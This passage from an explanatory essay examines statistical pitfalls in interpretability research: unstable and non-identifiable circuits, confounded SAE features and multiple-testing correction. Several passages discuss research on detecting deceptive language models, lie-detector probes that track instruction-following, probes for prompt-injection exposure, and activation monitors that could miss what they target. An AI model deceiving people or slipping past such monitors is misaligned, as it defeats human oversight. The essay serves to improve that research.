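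The results on the Mary-and-John task are less informative, although they look even worse, with two circuits sharing only one edge. All seven circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of examples. None of them reproduces the model's behaviour, so the differences between them are little evidence of how the network produces it.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. Better estimates or more data could stabilize an unstable circuit, but they would not resolve non-identifiability.

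### Different circuits, one computation

Two circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers built five versions of the task, four using words from different frequency bands and one using a mixture. They drew three datasets for each version and searched for circuits in five Pythia models with ACDC, the automated edge-by-edge pruning described earlier, which produced 75 circuits.

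Circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average edge overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 more, so most of the difference between circuits came from repeating the search on a new dataset. The low overlap in the largest model is therefore weak evidence that it handles rare and common words with different mechanisms.

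The circuits were also largely interchangeable. On average, a circuit lost only 2 or 3 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers tested it on the other bands. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five versions were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization".

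The one exception to the averages was in the largest model, where circuits found on the more common words scored about 72% on the rarer words, compared with about 83% for circuits found on the rarer words. The researchers attribute the gap to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. The gap did not appear in their second task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a noun.

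To check that the search could detect a difference between mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token told the model either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall it from a memorised table. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. The same search then produced circuits with an overlap of 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct, although it might miss a subtler difference in a large pretrained model.

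### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale tested whether the different circuits were interchangeable by checking whether pairs of them answered the same examples correctly. The pairs agreed on 60% of examples, but circuits can often agree by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of examples even if their errors are unrelated. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa for Mahale's circuits was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

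Measured by kappa, the two studies' results differ less clearly than this suggests. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in all but the smallest model, but that kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. By Mahale's standard, many of these circuits would not be interchangeable either. The researchers partly disagree about what counts as the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues test whether a circuit gets as many answers right on new inputs, while Mahale tests whether two circuits make the same mistakes.

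Surprisingly, circuits from the same band agreed less than circuits from different bands, possibly because same-band circuits always came from different datasets. If the researchers scored each circuit on its own test examples, they were comparing outputs on different examples, and kappa would be close to zero whatever the circuits did. Mahale's random samples of prompts could have had the same effect. Scoring every circuit on the same prompts would show whether the different prompts caused the low agreement.

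Many of Mahale's circuits may also have performed poorly. Their average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on size. If the score measures which of two names the circuit prefers, 51% is no better than chance, and two circuits performing at chance have no shared computation to detect. The search method may be partly responsible. Mahale used methods from the edge attribution patching family. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one of these on their copying task, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. ACDC circuits of the same size recovered roughly 90% or more.

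Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the prompt, while Mahale also changed the ablation method and the metric. These last two choices affect which question the analyst is asking. The edges whose removal breaks a behaviour may differ from the edges that can sustain it alone, so two analysts may find different circuits without either being wrong.

The two results are therefore compatible. Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism, at least when the circuits work well and the search method stays the same. But a claim that names particular layers or heads can still depend on the analyst's choices, even if every circuit carries out the same computation.

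### Comparing and combining circuits

Whether two models appear to share a circuit can also depend on how the analyst compares them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs and asked whether two versions of a model shared a circuit. When they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, the overlap was high. But many heads had equal scores, and the software always broke ties the same way. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was sometimes close to what random selection would give.

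One response is to report only the parts of a circuit that appear under a range of choices. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) starts with a graph of how a model's features affect one another on a single prompt. An analyst normally simplifies this graph by choosing one threshold for features and another for connections. Parekh tried nine combinations and kept only the connections that appeared under all of them. The nine circuits had an average overlap of about a third, partly because Parekh deliberately paired strict thresholds for one with lenient thresholds for the other. If each setting had been stricter than the last, the connections shared by all nine would have been the same as those in the strictest circuit.

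The consensus was about 40 times smaller than the set of all connections found under any setting. In a test on 20 prompts, patching its features from one prompt into another moved the model's output towards the first prompt's answer by an average of 19.4. Patching the same number of features, picked at random from those found under any setting, moved it by an average of 6.8. The analyst still has to choose which settings to include, and Parekh notes that the procedure does not guarantee any particular false discovery rate.

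Keeping only the edges that appear in every circuit can also be too strict. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the edges common to all five versions of the copying task recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, whereas the edges found in at least three versions recovered almost all of it. If a network has several routes to the same answer, each search may find a different one, and the edges common to every search may not form a complete route.

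## Where does the comparison with epidemiology hold, and where does it fail?

Circuit researchers choose among metrics and ablation methods much as epidemiologists choose which covariates to adjust for, and in both fields the choice can change the result. The other parts of an epidemiological study also have counterparts in interpretability, though some correspond only loosely.

| Epidemiology | Interpretability | Where the match is loose |
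|---|---|---|
| People | Prompts | Prompts are easy to produce, but those from one template are closely related |
| Exposures, such as foods | Features, heads, layers | An SAE's features depend on how someone trained it |
| Diseases | Behaviours or labels | Researchers often define the behaviour themselves |
| Subgroups, such as women over 60 | Datasets, prompt templates, token positions | The network may really work differently in each |
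| Covariates to adjust for | Metrics, ablation methods, thresholds | A different setting may ask a different question |
| Confounders, such as smoking | Input properties that go along with the label | Researchers can often rewrite the prompts to remove them |

Vitamin E is the same substance in every study, but interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object that researchers call features: single neurons, directions in the activations, entries in an SAE's dictionary, and parts of a circuit. Two SAEs for the same model can also contain different features. *Position* cites work from 2025 by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. A team may therefore fail to replicate a feature because its SAE's dictionary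 lacks it.

Epidemiology's suspicion of subgroup results applies less well to interpretability. When a drug seems to work only in women over 60, statisticians suspect that someone tried many subgroups, and they trust the result for all patients more. In interpretability, pooling can itself mislead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task trigger different circuits in GPT-2 small. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a dataset that mixes examples the model handles in different ways can produce one merged circuit. Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation, so a difference between templates does not prove that there are two mechanisms. But a researcher who reports each template separately may be trying to avoid a merged circuit rather than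 fishing for results.

### A confounder that survived the correction

The comparison holds best for confounders. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features that distinguish the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails the Mary-and-John task. They ran 300 prompts and tested 24,576 features at layer 8. After the Holm correction, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni, 146 features were still significant. The strongest, feature 17,491, was on average 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, describes it as responding to cryptographic keys.

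In each prompt, one person gives one of eight objects, such as "the keys", to the other. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first proposed that the word "keys" activates the model's concept of a cryptographic key, which interferes with the task. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys, compared with 19 of the other 255. But any feature that detects the word "keys" will predict failure on these prompts, whether or not it contributes to the failure. When the researchers removed feature 17,491 on the 45 prompts about keys, the model answered 2 correctly instead of 3.

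This case resembles that of the HIV drug abacavir, which doctors gave mainly to patients already at risk of heart disease. It also has the other features that the epidemiological critique describes: a large search, a striking top result and a plausible explanation devised afterwards. The correction for 24,576 tests worked as intended, since the association was not due to chance.

The 146 significant features also represent far fewer than 146 separate findings. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with five random seeds, feature 17,491 came first only once. The features that replaced it had all been in the original top five, with nearly the same scores, so they probably respond to the same prompts. *The piranha problem* (2021) proves that many variables cannot all correlate strongly with one outcome unless they also correlate with each other. If the variables are uncorrelated,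 the squares of their correlations with the outcome cannot add up to more than 1. In this experiment, 105 features had an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31 or more, but at most 10 uncorrelated features could have correlations that strong. Without the prompts about keys, only 5 features remained significant, although the test also had less power with 19 failures left.

The comparison with epidemiology fails because interpretability findings are much easier to check. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran the ablation on a laptop in less than ten minutes. Epidemiologists had to wait years for trials of vitamins, and they could never have removed one suspected cause from the same patients and observed the result.

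### Do cheap data remove the temptation?

*P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Some interpretability researchers see little reason to do it in their field, because a researcher who doubts a p-value of 0.03 can generate more prompts and find out whether the effect is real.

This argument is strong where more data are available. The best of 384 useless probes will score about 60% on 200 statements. If the researcher tests that one probe on 5,000 new statements, it will score between 48.6% and 51.4% about 95% of the time, and the finding will disappear. The researcher has to analyse the new data separately, because adding data to the original sample and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 is also p-hacking. With up to ten equal batches and a test after each, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

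However, cheap computing also makes it easier to search through many analyses. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that papers sweeping many configurations, metrics and ablations are particularly exposed to false positives. Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's pitfalls and point out that negative results and failed replications often stay in forum posts, chat servers and private messages.

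Researchers do not always collect the extra data. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review by twelve statisticians, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) write that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement. They call for multiple-testing methods in studies that screen thousands of neurons.

In some cases, more data would be hard to get or would not help. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, where a model deliberately creates a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only be reacting to the name, and a model that lies while playing a character may only be following instructions. Generating more examples like these would not show whether "deceptive"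 is the right label for any of them.

Computing time can also be a constraint. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing a circuit in Gemma-2 2B, a small model by current standards, took about a minute per prompt on an A100 GPU. At that speed, one GPU would take 50 hours to analyse 3,000 prompts and about 200 days to repeat the analysis on 100 randomised networks. A large laboratory could spread this over many GPUs, but a student might have to use fewer prompts or make fewer comparisons.

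Variety may be the scarcest resource. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts combine 29 names, 8 objects, 8 places and 4 templates, which allows about 208,000 different prompts but still only 8 objects. To test whether words with a second, technical meaning confuse the model in general, a researcher would need more such words, because more sentences about keys would add almost nothing.

### When everything is significant

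Collecting more data also creates a problem, because a large enough sample lets a test detect even a slight correlation between a feature and a label. The usual null hypothesis is that this correlation is exactly zero, which is rarely true of real text. If the true statements in a dataset are slightly shorter than the false ones on average, for example, any feature that responds to length, or to words common in short sentences, will correlate slightly with truth.

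The smallest correlation that counts as significant at the 0.05 level is about 1.96/√n for a single test, where n is the number of independent examples. With a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 features, it is about 4.81/√n.

| Examples | Smallest significant correlation, one test | With correction for 32,768 features | Share of variation explained at the corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.15 | 2.3% |
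| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.23% |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 0.023% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0048 | 0.0023% |

The correction raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.5 in every row, but using a hundred times as many examples lowers it by a factor of 10. A correction that is strict with 1,000 examples therefore excludes very little with a million.

Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't help either. If every feature correlates with the label, however slightly, then no positive result is false. The false discovery rate would be zero even if all 32,768 features were selected, and that list would not help anyone find the ones that matter.

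*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared SAE features with other ways of dividing up activations. Every p-value was below 0.001, so the study also reported *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The values of d ranged from 0.38 to 3.81, which made them much more useful than the p-values for comparing the results.

Researchers can also change the null hypothesis to test whether a correlation is larger than 0.1, for example, or larger than the best one from an equally large search of a randomised network. Choosing 0.1 requires a judgement about how large a correlation must be to matter. Comparing with a randomised network avoids that judgement but only tests whether training produced the association.

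A large effect size does not by itself show that a feature matters, because confounding can produce one. Feature 17,491 had an effect size (d) of 2.93, but removing it did not restore the model's performance.

### What correlations cannot reveal

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that no number of ordinary prompts can guarantee that a correlation will predict the effect of an intervention. Ordinary prompts vary the activations in only some directions. An intervention may push them in a direction that no ordinary prompt does, and the outputs on ordinary prompts then give no information about its effect. Two networks could give the same output on every ordinary prompt and still respond in opposite ways to the same intervention.

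Guo and colleagues illustrate the mismatch between a feature's statistical importance and the effect of removing it with the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes as "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the feature with the highest statistical importance score barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their results, but their broader tests also showed a mismatch. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, probes correctly predicted in 17–35% of cases whether removing a feature would make the right answer more or less likely. This was worse than guessing, probably because the probes read only the final token and so predicted no change for features that were active only earlier in the sentence.

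*Gradients* measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation. A researcher can calculate them with one extra pass through the network per prompt, and predictions from them had the right sign in 91–97% of cases. Epidemiologists face the same gap between association and effect, but they have no comparable way to calculate a treatment's effect from a patient's internal workings.

### Four kinds of failure

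Interpretability researchers can intervene more easily than epidemiologists, which may help them avoid false findings. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interventions do not automatically prevent such findings. It distinguishes four kinds of failure.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Would correcting for the number of tests help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the particular sample, seed or settings | The best of 384 useless probes | Yes, with errors that come from running many tests |
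| Misspecification | No explanation of the chosen kind fits well | A linear probe for information stored in a curved pattern | No |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits that both reproduce the behaviour | No |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | Calling a feature the cause of a failure because it predicts the failure | No, though interventions and null models can expose it |

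Multiple-testing correction addresses only part of the estimation error. It makes chance patterns less likely to be mistaken for findings, but it cannot make a circuit consistent across sets of prompts or reduce the inflation in the top-scoring candidate's score.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers non-identifiability the most fundamental failure and illustrates it with a small example that involves no statistics. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. A researcher looks for a circuit by keeping some units and setting the others to 0.

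| Units kept | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher could report that the network works through A, and another that it works through B. Both circuits give the right output for every possible input, so there is no sampling error, and neither more data nor a stricter threshold could decide between them. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because each has one unit. Removing one unit at a time from the full network would wrongly suggest that neither unit matters, because the other would still carry the input and the output would never change.

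The interventions in the last two columns of the table settle the question. When X is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the full network outputs 1 but the circuit with only B still outputs 0, so that circuit is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units matches the full network every time.

In this example, the researcher knows which units to force, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the competing explanations, and the backup routes may operate only in some contexts. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that when a researcher removes an important component of a language model, other components can compensate. They called this the "hydra effect". Until an intervention separates the explanations, the accurate conclusion is that either route is sufficient. Additional interventions can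 only shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly, so more kinds are worth trying even when the first few give a clear answer.

### How often do papers correct?

Critics of epidemiology can often count the p-values in a paper and correct for multiple testing themselves. This is rarely possible in interpretability, where many papers report only a ranking, a heat map or a set of examples. Some interpretability papers do make a correction. *VFUSE* (2026), a search for features linked to the virulence of proteins, controls the false discovery rate across 12,288 features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) also controls it when selecting 129 of 512 features for sentiment. These examples are too few to show how common such corrections are.

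No published survey seems to have counted how often interpretability papers correct for multiple testing. The closest is the audit in *Position*, which examined whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers in its main sample had a section on those assumptions or included a test that could have shown its claim to be false. *Position* did not examine multiple testing, and it selected the papers deliberately, so the results are not an estimate for the whole field. A second audit of 30 papers relied on titles, abstracts and publication details, so it would have missed most statistical corrections.

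Surveys of machine learning more broadly suggest that formal tests used to be rare. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) searched the 194 papers accepted at a major conference in 2017 and found that 11 mentioned confidence intervals and another 11 used hypothesis-testing terms. In a separate review, *NIPS* (2018) found that only 3% of eligible papers formally tested a new algorithm against a suitable baseline.

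Practice has since improved in at least one area. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 studies of a technique that creates artificial examples of rare categories. The share of studies without any significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. Across all years, 27 studies corrected for multiple comparisons, and 19 ran uncorrected pairwise tests even though they typically compared the new method with six competitors. Interpretability could be better or worse, since its researchers run different kinds of search and have different habits.

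No one has therefore measured what share of interpretability findings are false because of multiple testing. Counting how many findings were corrected for it would not give that share, because uncorrected findings may be true and confounding may make corrected ones false. It would be better to repeat the analyses behind a random sample of published findings on new prompts. For many findings, this would cost far less than the trials that tested Young and Karr's 52 claims.

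## Which results need adjusting, and which tests belong together?

Judging how many interpretability papers should have corrected for multiple testing requires a rule for when to correct, and statisticians have never agreed on one. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) collects the advice given to medical researchers, which ranges from never adjusting to always adjusting. Some experts recommend adjusting only in planned studies, and others only in unplanned ones. The paper instead proposes a single rule, that researchers should adjust if and only if they emphasise some results because of their small p-values.

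### Adjusting for emphasis

Hoffmann and colleagues reason that the harm comes from choosing which results to discuss based on how they turned out, not from running many tests. If researchers run 50 tests and focus on the three with the smallest p-values, all 50 belong to the same family. Controls and plausibility checks don't belong to it, because researchers would report them the same way whatever the result. In *To adjust or not to adjust*, an earlier sketch of the rule, Boulesteix and Hoffmann (2024) also say that it applies equally to studies labelled exploratory and confirmatory.

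The rule can make a family much smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues imagine an experiment that compares two drugs with a placebo on two outcomes, at four time points and three doses, in mice with mild or severe disease. That makes 96 tests. But one drug is already known to work and serves only as a check. An effect at a low dose but not at a high one, or only in the severely ill mice, would look like a mistake rather than a discovery. Only the two outcomes and four time points give chance results that could be reported as discoveries, so the family has eight tests. This works only if the researchers would actually treat a success confined to the severely ill mice as a failed experiment.

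A harder case is a company that tests three doses of a drug, gets a significant result only for dose 3, and proposes to sell dose 3. The company could cite Rubin (2024), who argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that researchers need to adjust only when they claim that at least one of several hypotheses is true. Someone who tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics has a 5% chance of a false positive for biology, however many other disciplines they test. Rubin is right about any hypothesis chosen beforehand. But the company would have sold whichever dose was significant, and if the drug does nothing and the tests are independent, at least one dose will be significant 14% of the time. Hoffmann and colleagues would have the company adjust, because recommending one dose is a form of emphasis. They suggest checking whether the conclusion would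 still make sense if the company had simply listed the three unadjusted p-values.

Their treatment of a study of seven vitamins is less convincing. They say the researchers must adjust for seven tests to announce that vitamins D and B12 are risk factors for death, but not to announce that two of the seven vitamins are. Yet the second announcement is still a claim that two effects are real. It would be safer to write that two of seven tests gave p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce 0.35 such results on average.

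Hoffmann and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to any quantity researchers highlight because it is extreme, so the rule also covers rankings of features and heads.

### Four interpretability reports

| What the researcher reports | Adjust? | Family |
|---|---|---|
| A probe's accuracy at all 32 layers, with no layer singled out | No | None |
| "Layer 17 encodes deception" | Yes | Every layer, token position, probe type and dataset that could have supplied the claim |
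| The top 20 features for a concept | Yes | Every feature in the ranking |
| The effect of one attention head, predicted from earlier work | No | That one test |

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo and Yoo, 2025) reports that probes for deception score about 50% in the early layers, do best in the middle layers and decline slightly towards the end. As a description of how scores change across layers, this needs no adjustment. The reported maximum of more than 90% is open to selection bias because it singles out the best result.

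Readers can also select among a paper's results. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) shows probe accuracy at every layer, with peaks near layer 14 in one model and layer 21 in another. Tiwari and colleagues cited those two peaks when they built on that work. Hoffmann and colleagues advise researchers to print adjusted p-values next to the raw ones, for readers who will pick out the best results.

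If a researcher probed every layer of a 32-layer model that contained no information about deception, and the layers were independent, at least one layer would still pass the 0.05 level 81% of the time. A researcher who also tried four token positions and three kinds of probe has a family of 384 tests. Whether tests for other concepts belong in the same family depends on what the researcher planned to report. A researcher who would have reported results for deception, flattery and sarcasm regardless of the outcome can treat each concept as its own family, but one who probed for all three and wrote about whichever worked has to count the tests for all three together.

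Sometimes adjusting for multiple tests matters for identifying the best layer but not for showing that a signal exists. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when an AI agent has just read a malicious instruction hidden in, for example, an email. For each of eight models, they report the layer that did best on the held-out data and state that this choice is only descriptive. The best layers scored 0.934 to 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Selecting the best of a few dozen layers can't explain a gap that large, though the selected layer could easily be a few places away from the true best one. For a working detector, they recommend choosing the layer on a separate calibration set.

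Correcting for multiple tests does not remove confounders, so a result can survive correction and still not justify the word "deception". In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested existing probes on a model playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. Most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 at telling the characters' false answers from the model's usual true ones. The researchers then built a test in which only the wrong answer followed the user's formatting instructions. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on this test, mostly ranking the false answers as more truthful, because they had largely been tracking whether an answer followed instructions.

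**The top 20 features.** Among 32,768 features that have nothing to do with a concept, about 33 will have p-values below 0.001, so a search through noise would produce a top 20 that all pass that level. Fixing the length of the list in advance doesn't change this. Hoffmann and colleagues discuss biologists who follow up as many markers as their laboratory can afford, and conclude that the biologists still need to adjust over every marker they ranked.

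The family of tests can be smaller if the researcher divides the search beforehand. Guo and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate separately within each task, which is appropriate as long as they report every task, not just those with good results. Hoffmann and colleagues give a similar example with 23,081 markers of one molecular type and 825 of another. Researchers can adjust for each type separately if they will report both regardless of the results. If they will focus on whichever type looks more promising, they have to adjust for all 23,906 markers, which makes the threshold for the smaller group 29 times as strict.

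The rule misses cases where researchers select results without using a number. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* criticizes picking out features that "look interpretable". A feature chosen for its appealing top examples may have an unremarkable p-value, but the researcher has still searched the whole dictionary to find it.

A researcher who predicts that one head of GPT-2 small matters for a task does not need to correct for the other 143, even after testing them all, provided that the predicted head would have been the main result whatever the tests showed. The prediction has to specify the metric, the ablation method and the prompts, or the researcher can still choose among those. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, describes a strict version of this, in which the researchers wrote their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis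 code and stored a time-stamped record before training any of the networks for the final test. If earlier work suggests five heads and the report highlights the one that worked, the family consists of five tests. If the predicted head fails and the researcher reports a different one, the family consists of all 144.

### Same data, different conclusions

All these verdicts depend on what the researcher would have done if the results had been different. In *Dealing with multiple testing*, Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) give a strange example in which researchers compare a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value is 0.007, for the Karnofsky index, a rating of how well patients function. A Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07, so the researchers have found nothing significant. If they had named the index as their main interest beforehand, they could have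 reported 0.007.

Now suppose that a second group, which studies only the Karnofsky index, asks the first group for only that variable. It runs one test and can call the result significant. But if the first group had approached the second, the second would have to adjust, because the first could have contacted specialists in whichever characteristic came out best. The patients and measurements are the same in every version, and if the two groups met informally, nobody may remember which one brought up the index.

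Even a single test can need adjusting. If a scientist tests 100 people and gets a p-value of 0.036, the result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. But if the scientist had privately planned to test another 100 people after a disappointing result, the correct threshold is stricter and the result is no longer significant, even though the scientist never recruited them.

Pawitan and Sjölander trace the puzzle to two uses of the p-value. It measures how badly one set of data fits the null hypothesis, regardless of what the researchers intended. It also serves as an error rate over imagined repetitions of the study, which can't be specified without knowing what the researchers would have done each time. Clinical trials avoid the problem because researchers must register their plans. Elsewhere, Pawitan and Sjölander would treat a discovery as provisional until another study confirms it.

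The rule about emphasis only partly solves this problem. Readers can see what a title emphasises, so they don't have to guess what the researchers planned, but they can't see whether the researchers emphasised a result because of its p-value. Boulesteix and Hoffmann admit that people easily convince themselves afterwards that they had always meant to focus on the significant result, and they expect the rule to work best with preregistration.

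### Shared dictionaries and shared datasets

The second group in the Karnofsky example resembles anyone who downloads a public SAE. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, which any number of teams can search. Suppose 100 teams each test one feature for one property, using their own prompts, and none of the features has the property. About five teams will get a significant result even though each ran only one test, and those five are the most likely to publish. Candidate-gene researchers were in the same position, and Pawitan and Sjölander see no way for such teams to prevent the problem.

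One advantage of sharing a dictionary is that if a result is due to chance in one team's prompts, another team can find out by testing exactly the same feature on new ones. Sharing a dataset is worse, because every team then works with the same chance correlations. If a feature happens to correlate with truth in one popular set of 500 statements, every team that uses those statements will find the correlation, so ten papers that agree will be no better evidence than one.

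Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, argue that a new paper does not create a new family of tests. If one researcher runs two tests on a dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04, a Bonferroni correction leaves one finding, but if two researchers run one test each, both findings are published. They point out that if a different author or a later date started a new family, researchers could avoid the correction by waiting between tests or having friends run some of them.

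Thompson and colleagues tried this on a public collection of brain scans, relating 68 measurements of the brain to 182 measures of behaviour. Correcting for all 12,376 tests together left two findings. Treating each behaviour as a separate paper, with a Bonferroni correction inside each, gave 30 findings in 29 papers. Thompson and colleagues go too far in taking most of the increase to be false positives. With a 5% error rate in each of 182 papers, about nine would contain false positives on average. Either many of the 29 contain real effects, or related behaviours produced false positives together.

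One proposed remedy is a threshold that becomes stricter each time someone reuses the data, which requires knowing how many tests other people have run, including unpublished ones. *OpenML*, a review of a platform for sharing machine-learning datasets, accepts that constant reuse could mislead researchers but reports no known documented case. That is somewhat reassuring for large prediction benchmarks, but less so for a search through 32,768 features on a few hundred prompts.

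In practice, fields decide by convention which tests belong together. Geneticists apply their threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ to each disease separately, however many diseases they study. An interpretability team could reasonably count everything it tried itself, name the public dictionary and dataset it used, and check the result on prompts nobody has used before.

### Searching for hypotheses

Rothman's advice to follow up leads rather than miss something suits much of interpretability research, because following up is often quick. Suppose a search gives 20 candidate features, of which 5 are real, and each takes ten minutes to test by ablation. Testing all 20 takes 200 minutes. A strict correction that left four candidates, two of them real, would save 160 minutes but lose three real features.

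The researcher should present the 20 features as candidates, not findings. Even an exploratory report should give the size of the search and what chance would produce, because, as Greenland and Hofman warned, intuition is a poor guide to luck in a large search. For example, the researcher could write "Of 32,768 features, these 20 correlated most strongly with deception on 500 prompts, and we have not yet tested them on others" rather than "We found 20 deception features". Similarly, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* marks its table of scores by layer as "descriptive only".

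*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also asks researchers to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried and which models they tested during development, because such runs are easy to do and would not otherwise appear in the finished paper. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating whether a claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and which other explanations have not been ruled out.

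### What the errors cost

How strict to be depends on how the finding will be used. It makes sense to act on a finding if its probability of being true exceeds F / (F + M), where F is how bad it is to act on a false finding and M is how bad it is to ignore a true one. If missing a real feature is 20 times as bad as wasting ten minutes on an ablation of a false one, any candidate with a probability above about 5% is worth ablating. If relying on a false finding is 20 times as bad as doing without a true one, the probability should be above about 95%.

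A finding comes closer to the second situation when a company builds a monitor on it. Dong and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic already use classifiers that run on a model's activations. A monitor based on a chance pattern would miss what it was meant to catch while people trusted it. Testing on new examples would expose a chance pattern, but it might not expose a probe that tracked obedience. But a weak probe that adds a little to several other safeguards may be worth keeping, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

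Readers of a regulatory filing cannot repeat the search and want a definite answer. Pawitan and Sjölander observe that scientists mostly fear missing a discovery, while the public dislikes being misled. Both points favour strict correction when a company claims to have found the mechanism behind a safe behaviour.

Correcting for many tests helps a company that claims to have found nothing. Suppose a company reports in a filing that no feature was significantly associated with deception after correction for 32,768 tests on 1,000 prompts. A feature with a true correlation of 0.1 would pass the corrected threshold only about 5% of the time, compared with 88% for an uncorrected test, so the correction would make a clean result likely even if such a feature existed. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not help someone who hopes to confirm a null hypothesis. The company should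 instead report how large an association its search could have missed.

Greenland and Hofman advise asking who gains from each choice of adjustment. A developer gains from a lenient adjustment when reporting that a safeguard works and from a strict one when reporting that a danger is absent, so a regulator has good reason to ask for both the raw and the adjusted results in either case.

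## Which corrections suit a sweep over layers, attention heads and probes?

Once researchers have decided which tests belong to a family, they need to correct for the number of tests in it. For a dozen layers or a few hundred heads, the main options are two simple corrections, Bonferroni and Holm, and a permutation test that repeats the whole sweep on shuffled labels. The permutation test takes more computing but usually detects more effects, because it accounts for the correlation between layers' results.

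### Bonferroni and Holm

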